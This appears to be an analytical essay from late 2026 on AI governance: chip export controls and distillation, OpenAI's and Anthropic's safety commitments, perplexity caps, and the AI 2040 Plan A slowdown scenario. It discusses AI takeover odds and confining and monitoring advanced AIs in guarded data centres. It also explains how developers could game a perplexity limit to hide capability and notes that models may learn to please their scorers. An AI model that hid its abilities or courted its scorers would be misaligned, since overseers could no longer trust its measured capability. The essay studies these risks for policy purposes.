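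American officials had foreseen that the controls would push China towards self-reliance, and by early 2025 Rhodium Group thought they had implicitly accepted this drawback. They were slower to deal with companies that obtained American chips outside China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Because the controls applied to physical exports, Chinese companies could also use such chips without smuggling them, by renting them in Malaysia over the internet.

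BIS moved to close this gap in November 2026, four years after the first controls. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China. A chip's rating in these units is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them:

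12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760.

Developers train the largest models on many thousands of such chips, so the limit is low. But an operator could try to divide its customers among separate data centres, so BIS adds together sites that share work over a network. BIS also tightened licensing for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track chips after their sale, an idea that also appears in the AI 2040 roadmap.

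Lack of information does not fully explain the delay. The Commerce Department had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to cover remote access. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the department did not act on feedback for diplomatic reasons. In its press release, BIS (2026) noted, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule.

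### Answers instead of chips

Developers can also get some of the benefit of American compute without controlling any American chips. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation from November, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company reports and government documents. Reuters found that distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that the Chinese government was encouraging it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers.

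In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. Once the American model has solved a hard problem, the Chinese team can train on the solution as often as it likes.

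Distillation is legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. It cannot copy all of a teacher model's abilities, and the student model's developer still needs some advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese models.

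People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation matters. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it just one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and American officials have an interest in blaming copying rather than the failure of their own controls. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how good Chinese models would be without it.

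### A gap of about three months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. For each open model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

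This is an imperfect measure of the gap between the two countries, because companies in either one may have had stronger models that they had not released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set of tests is a poor guide to the gap over several years. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure, about 4.4 months, from different data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

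The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every *D* months, a lag of *L* months means the leader can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With Mozilla's lag and a doubling time of 5.5 months, the ratio is about 1.7. With the same lag and half the doubling time, the ratio would be about 3.

### Whether the controls worked

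Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, so a gap of only three months after four years doesn't show that they achieved little. China has many skilled engineers and well-funded companies, and it might have caught up or taken the lead if those companies had been free to buy as many chips as they wanted. DeepSeek's complaint about its chip shortage supports this view. So do companies' efforts to smuggle chips or rent them abroad, since they would have had little reason to do so if good enough chips had been plentiful at home.

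The gap between the best models also does not measure how many copies each country can run. A Chinese company could match an American model three months later and still lack the chips to offer it to as many customers or use it as heavily in its own research. Distillation does not remove this limit. It also works best for a follower, because it requires a better model to learn from. It could therefore keep Chinese developers close behind without helping them much to overtake.

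US officials had expected the controls to hurt more as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips spread through American data centres in 2025 and 2026, but Raschka's figures do not show Chinese models falling further behind. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Three models are too few to establish a trend. Restricted chips also kept reaching China throughout, so the figures are better evidence against the controls as the government ran them than against restricting chips in general. The controls may also have strengthened Huawei and SMIC by giving them customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

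The American government never set a numerical target for judging whether the export controls worked. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Under that standard, supporters and critics can disagree about whether any given lead is large enough. Comparing developers within China would be more informative. If those with large stockpiles or rented chips abroad consistently released better models than equally skilled rivals without them, that would be good evidence that the shortage of chips was holding the others back.

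## Safety plans made by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, published plans with deadlines, percentages or thresholds, unlike the American officials behind the chip controls. Outsiders can therefore compare what the companies promised with what they did. Both companies changed course within a few years, and people disagree about whether they did so because they had learned something or because they were under competitive pressure.

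### Superalignment and its missing compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. The team was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI pledged it 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then.

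OpenAI dissolved the team after about ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20 per cent. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

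One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent it had pledged. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the total in the fourth year. A fixed amount would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company bought more chips. If its compute had doubled every year, 20 per cent of the July 2023 total would have been 10 per cent of the total a year later and little more than 1 per cent after four years. The ambiguity would have made it hard for the team to prove that OpenAI had broken the pledge in any particular quarter.

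OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AI with broad human abilities, and that the company would have to learn from experience. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints their statement. The lack of a playbook is a fair reason to change a research programme that nobody had tried before, but it does not explain why OpenAI never delivered the promised compute. OpenAI had not announced any change to its pledge, and the public learned of the shortfall because insiders talked to a reporter.

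### Anthropic's if-then commitments

Leike moved to Anthropic, which had published its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its writers expected new dangers but did not know when they would appear, so they made conditional promises instead of setting dates. In its original form, the policy worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic names a dangerous ability, such as knowing enough biology to help somebody make a weapon.
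2. Staff test new models for it at regular intervals.
3. If a model has the ability, Anthropic must apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Level 3, for example, requires filters against dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run it.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic stops developing and releasing more powerful models until they are.

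PC Gamer quotes the original wording of the last step: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also treats this as a commitment to pause. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined because it could not yet tell what they would require.

The thresholds are triggers, like those in the Thames plan. But the Environment Agency cannot choose how fast the sea rises, whereas Anthropic built the models, tested them, judged the results and could rewrite the rules. Anthropic (2026) logs the changes on its website:

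| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First thresholds and safety levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A further weapons threshold; two thresholds for AI research instead of one |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More kinds of insider outside the level 3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; new public goals and risk reports |
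| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; more power for an oversight trust; revised weapons threshold |

Some of these changes came from experience. In October 2024 Anthropic volunteered more about its own failures than most planners at Kongwa or in Moscow had. It admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests were not designed to give the safety margin mentioned in the policy, because nobody knew how to calculate it reliably.

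Anthropic responded to the late tests, though, by doubling the time between them. It reasonably wanted to avoid rushed work, but longer gaps also mean less warning. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, it grows by 46 per cent in three months and by 113 per cent in six.

Version 2.2 is harder to describe as learning. Anthropic amended a footnote in May 2025, the month it first activated level 3, so that the security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but it narrowed the requirement just as the requirement took effect.

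### The end of the promise to pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended more on subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer obliged it to pause.

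Anthropic (2026) explained in the announcement that the thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models become available before such trials end.

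Anthropic also thought it could not meet the highest safety levels alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that meeting its strictest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible", and expected a developer would need help from national security agencies to do so. But governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Competition was the most controversial reason Anthropic gave for the decision. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

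Anthropic could hardly have discovered that the thresholds were blurred without running the tests. The blurring is a reason to improve the tests or widen the margin, but not to drop the pause. When staff could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, they had applied the stricter safeguards anyway, and Anthropic reported that the burden was reasonable.

The argument about rivals does support dropping the pause, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. Since then, government help had become less likely. The company had hoped that governments would see the danger and coordinate a response by the time its models reached the higher thresholds. An adaptive plan should drop outdated premises like this one, so the revision was partly a result of learning. However, most of what Anthropic had learned concerned politics and competitors, and none of it reduced the risk from a dangerous model.

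Even before the rewrite, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calls this a "relaxation of commitments". In the rewrite, Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet. It rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose, and announced the change openly.

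Many outsiders still thought that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not. If a company drops a commitment shortly before it might become hard to keep, employees, governments and rivals have less reason to rely on the next one.

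In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding public goals. These should give outsiders more information than before. By April 2026, Anthropic had achieved two of the goals: launching some ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on how its data-retention policies affected its safeguards. Both were easy to verify, but a company can launch a project or finish a report without becoming much safer. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the work.

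### The AI research threshold

One of the remaining thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it can compress two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Doubling the rate of progress is probably harder, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

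The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects the acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what current models had done. As on the Thames, acting on a forecast makes sense because safeguards take time to build. Forecasts are easier to distort than measurements, but Anthropic used one to reach an inconvenient conclusion. Making the statement in a share filing may have helped, since American law penalises companies that mislead investors, whereas a voluntary safety policy has no comparable enforcer.

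Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's report, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, and reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so their number is weak evidence for any particular remedy, though the charge of inconsistency does not depend on who signed.

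Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a general answer to it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The policy's history offers some support for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such frameworks.

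Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages other companies to do the same. Amodei concedes that the approach works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Rivals who copied Anthropic's commitments could also copy its retreat from them.

### Six weeks of delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial"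 in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports this figure and considers it slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic did not delay its research, so its staff could keep looking for better methods and use them when the run began.

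Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects these measures to do more than the training delay if companies apply them throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI matches the best human AI researchers | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
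|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it delays each new model's contribution to the next, and these delays accumulate. The figures for the longer period rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All these estimates come from the group's own model of AI progress, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

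Both descriptions of the six weeks could be right, because a delay can use up much of Anthropic's lead over its American competitors and still barely affect when somebody builds a dangerous system. The value of the delay also depends on more than how many days it postpones dangerous capabilities, since Amodei's stated purpose was to have better safeguards in place before training began. If six weeks is long enough to finish important security work, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

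Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks that companies can make the risks very small, and that a general pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks that reducing the risks that far will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks the United States should pause now and try to negotiate an international agreement.

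### A limit based on predicting text

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each limit. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed earlier that month.

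Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = exp(loss).

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The perplexity is about 3.4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 3.4 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that developers agree to stay above.

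Using perplexity has an advantage over the training-compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can build a better model without using more compute, but the improvement will show up in the model's perplexity. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's own figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

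Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer also published the company's figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called perplexity an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reinforce whatever earns a high score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, described two problems Anthropic sees with a limit. Laboratories would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, since a model may learn to please whoever scores it. They could also use the time to find better training methods.

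A measure based on pretraining loss can miss large differences in capability. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

To estimate how much a cap might slow progress, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity but different release dates. These models improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. This suggests that a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because the developers in the sample were free to improve pretraining and had no special reason to concentrate all their effort on later stages. Ivanov also warns that the result may not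 apply to the leading closed models.

### Looking worse on purpose

Companies usually try to make their models look good on tests, but a limit on perplexity would reward them for making their models look less capable than they are. Soviet managers similarly hid capacity to keep their targets low. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to real text containing a Z.

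A subtler version would be harder to spot. Take a model with a loss of 1, and so a perplexity of 2.7. Its developer trains it to make one token in every hundred, perhaps some rare symbols, a billion times less likely. The loss rises by

0.01 × ln(1,000,000,000) ≈ 0.21,

which puts the perplexity at about 3.3. The model would appear to be safely above the floor while remaining just as good at mathematics or hacking.

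Larsen and colleagues think that competent auditors would catch the crude tricks by reading the training code and data. They are less sure about honest borderline cases, such as a company changing how it divides text into tokens or training its model to predict several tokens at once. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe, because perplexity is at least a definite number.

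They worry more that researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit did not yet allow them to use. If the company later broke the limit, or somebody stole the methods, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. They also think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

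Still, they would welcome the proposal, because nearly every way of slowing AI lets something build up, and even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining, and had proposed combining it with other measurements. That is a reason not to discount Anthropic's criticism just because Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI. The two companies therefore disagree less about the facts than about how much to rely on perplexity.

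### Who may change the commitment

Downes (2026), commenting on OpenAI's statement, called evolving limits a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Adaptive plans are open to this criticism because they let a developer weaken its commitments as well as correct them. The criticism is accurate if a developer can move a limit whenever it becomes inconvenient, but too harsh if the limit moves only after the developer has demonstrated better safeguards.

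According to Semafor, one Anthropic board member described the February rewrite as a more flexible alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Homer's Odysseus has his sailors tie him up before they pass the Sirens because he knows he will want to steer towards them, and the ropes would be useless if he could untie them. Anthropic's promise to pause was meant for a time when competitors were moving fast and stopping would hurt the company, and the company cited those conditions when it dropped the promise.

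A ban on revisions would not solve the problem, because some plans need to change. China's government kept to its grain quotas in 1959 while villagers starved, and Anthropic would have been wrong to keep using tests it knew were poor. A better rule might let a company tighten its commitments at any time but require someone else's consent to loosen them.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for the company to choose a lenient critic, but does not let the trust veto changes to its safety policy. Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of companies' if-then plans, and that companies post bonds that they forfeit if they fail to act when their own triggers are met. Mengesha expects resistance,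 because firms value the freedom that such triggers take away. Triggers that are too sensitive also cause false alarms, which create pressure to relax the rules, while triggers set too high let harm build up unnoticed.

Amodei's proposed law would let the government block dangerous training runs and releases, and would let a qualified agency lengthen the waiting period. Officials would not be judging their own products, though they can also give way to industry, as some of the reversals in the chip controls suggest. Larsen and colleagues would want a reasonable third party to adjudicate limits on perplexity. Pachocki's published proposal does not name a third party, so each developer could end up deciding for itself when its safeguards were good enough to go further.

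## AI 2040: Plan A, a roadmap to superintelligence

A company that limits itself does little to hold back its rivals. The AI Futures Project, the group that estimated how little Anthropic's six-week delay would slow AI down, therefore proposes that the United States and China limit each other. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the launch of its plan, AI 2040: Plan A, on 9 July 2026. Under the plan, the two governments would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040 and use the extra years to learn how to build it safely. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, but one plausible enough to aim for.

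Thomas Larsen led the work and wrote the plan with five others. The plan is a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director and a former OpenAI researcher, told a Lawfare podcast that many ambitious plans for AI turn out not to work once somebody thinks through how to carry them out. The team wanted to test its own plan this way. They assume that American leaders choose wisely, while other governments follow their own interests and obstruct the United States when that benefits them. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains this in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

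### Finding the chips

The story's turning point comes in 2029, when the US president decides that nobody can control AI while the race with China continues, and offers China a joint set of rules. China accepts because it also fears losing control of AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It is based on chips, which are much harder to hide than software. Only a few factories make the advanced ones, and most of the chips sit in enormous data centres. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the search would go. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million, declare them first. Within a year, the two governments account for the chips of every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's total, or the equivalent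 of about 2,800 H100s. They cannot trace about 1 per cent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers. Investigators find half of these missing chips by spotting data centres on satellite images, and both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

Meanwhile, both countries stop all new training. Companies can keep running their existing models, and each government fits devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training a new one. Alexander expects these devices to take a year or two to develop. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the first set would cost a few billion dollars.

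Alexander says the team estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Hamamoto points out that the main text gives a slightly more optimistic figure, with each country confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. The missing share would still be a lot of chips. If 2,800 H100s are 0.001 per cent of the world's total, the total is 280 million, and 1.5 per cent of that is 4.2 million.

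"AI 2040: Plan A" projects that the rest of the world will outgrow a hidden stock of 4.2 million H100-equivalents. In its scenario, the total reaches 60 billion in 2034, and the hidden chips would then make up about 0.007 per cent of it. Alexander reports the authors' calculation that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

### Open research and a rising ceiling

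Training resumes in 2030. Private companies still build the models, and each country regulates its own companies, but everyone else can check what those companies are doing. Developers must publish how they design and train frontier models, but they keep the finished weights secret. AI 2040: Plan A calls this "total research transparency". It would let academics and rival companies spot a dangerous method or a hidden loyalty built into a model. It would also remove much of the reason to race for better algorithms, since everyone would get them at once.

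A secret project could also read the published research. AI 2040: Plan A gives a very rough guess that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under its plan, compared with about a seventh under the strictest secrecy. It accepts this because it considers bad regulation a bigger worry than secret projects, and it expects regulators to do better if outsiders can check the evidence.

The two governments also set a ceiling on how capable AI may become, and raise it together. They encourage companies to improve their models through bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can shut down a data centre but can't erase people's knowledge of an algorithm.

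Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. They do not yet trust these systems, so they confine them to guarded data centres. AIs from other companies and countries monitor the systems, and people investigate anything suspicious. Alexander writes that such precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so the pause has to come before one exists. Billions of copies of the AIs then work on alignment. Once people are very confident that they have solved it, around 2040, they begin handing some control to AIs and let development continue towards superintelligence.

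"Plan A" also addresses what happens if someone breaks the deal. It proposes that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and that China build its own in Canada. If the deal collapses, each country can destroy or disable the other's new chips without attacking the other's territory. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because both would be destroyed.

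Life would still change extremely fast during this slowdown. The American economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032 alone, according to Hamamoto, and AI and robots do about 85 per cent of all work, by value, in 2035. Fees for using compute and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend". At the launch, Alexander described a dividend rising from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. By October the authors had changed these figures to $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. They say they are unsure of such numbers, and James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50 per cent growth in a year.

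### The authors' odds

The authors do not expect governments to follow the plan. Hamamoto cites one of the supplements, in which five authors put the chance that Plan A happens at 3 to 15 per cent. 80,000 Hours reports 5 to 20 per cent, a range that may be higher because it covers Plan A "or something like it".

Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, also compared how each plan would turn out if governments or companies attempted it starting in early 2029. The last column gives the range across all five.

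| Plan | Years from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | about 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's projects to gain time | 2 to 3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
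| D: race | about 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland gives Plan A a 28 per cent chance of ending with AIs seizing control. He says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, only that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

The deal also has to last. Lifland thinks there is roughly a 35 to 40 per cent risk that it would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. If the risk were the same over the next five years, the deal would have about a 36 to 42 per cent chance (0.60² to 0.65²) of surviving the decade without serious impairment. Lifland suspects that better AI would help stabilise the deal, which could make the later risk lower.

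"AI 2040: Plan A" does not propose going more slowly, mainly because the international agreement it relies on might collapse. Alexander notes that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms will also keep improving, until somebody can train a dangerous model on a few scattered computers that no inspector would find.

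### Krier's charge of central planning

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) quotes and answers nine objections to the plan from Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government. His second objection is closest to the older arguments about development planning. Krier argues that governments usually write strategies that keep many options open, whereas Plan A is a step-by-step guide worked out from first principles. He says this approach might suit a narrow question, but applied to AI and the whole economy it resembles "the worst versions of dirigiste central planning". In his view, a small elite would decide which research to allow, cap the world's compute and robots, and collect the profits from the scarcity it created.

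Krier thinks that societies should keep relying on trial and error, except for a few risks such as engineered diseases. People learn about a technology by developing it, and if they had paused at GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019, they would understand far less about AI today.

The authors reply that they propose no central planner. Regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous methods, and private companies would try their own approaches to alignment. More companies and countries would reach the frontier under the plan than in a race. In the discussion below the reply, one author adds that the plan uses tradable permits where possible because they leave more to the market than other kinds of regulation.

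Suppose governments allow the world to add 100 million chips in a year and issue a tradable permit for each one. A hospital software company expects to earn $30,000 from one more chip, and an advertising company expects to earn $20,000. If the advertising company holds a permit, it can sell it to the hospital software company for $25,000. Both companies gain, and no official has to know what either would do with the chip.

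This partly answers Hayek's objection to planning, since companies can learn from the price of a permit how much others want the chips. But officials still have to choose the total, and they can't learn from a market how many chips are safe. The same author admits that permits are harder to design for progress in algorithms, where regulators would have to judge the research itself. He also concedes that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, which is a drawback for anyone who expects them to handle it badly.

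Even so, "central planning" is a poor description of the proposal. Soviet planners told factories what to produce, whereas companies under Plan A would choose their own products and customers, within limits on compute use and model capability. Those limits would be very strict, though, and Krier is right that a mistake in setting them would affect the whole industry.

The authors say that Krier has the point about trial and error backwards. In a race, developers would have at most a few months to try different ways of aligning their models before handing over to them. Plan A would give them about ten more years to experiment, with the evidence open to academics and the public.

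This reply is convincing only if AI would otherwise advance as fast as the authors expect. In Lifland's table, about a year separates automated coding from AI able to take over, which leaves little time to learn from mistakes. Krier expects a much more gradual change. If he is right, people would have many years to experiment even without Plan A, and its heavy controls would bring little benefit. The two sides also disagree about how many mistakes people could survive. Lindblom's small steps work best when officials can undo an error, but the authors fear that people could not recover from a misaligned superintelligence.

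Krier's third objection is that devices for inspecting data centres and powers to shut them down would also be useful to a repressive government. The authors reply that the president can already take over a company under emergency laws or block its products with export controls, and that publishing research would at least let the public see what was happening. One reader objected that invoking such powers uses up a government's political capital and may fail in court. This objection is fair, because permanent inspection would make this kind of control routine.

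### What the plan fixes and what it leaves open

Krier and the authors disagree so sharply partly because Plan A is very specific about some things and vague about others.

| Subject | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Both countries trace them and inspect the data centres | Which devices will do the checking |
| Research | Developers publish their methods | Which methods regulators will ban |
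| Capability | Both countries raise the ceiling together and pause near the top human level | How fast the ceiling rises and how long the pause lasts |
| Broken deals | Each side can destroy the other's new compute | How countries settle disputes before that point |
| Superintelligence | It has to wait for high confidence in alignment | What evidence is good enough, and when it will arrive |

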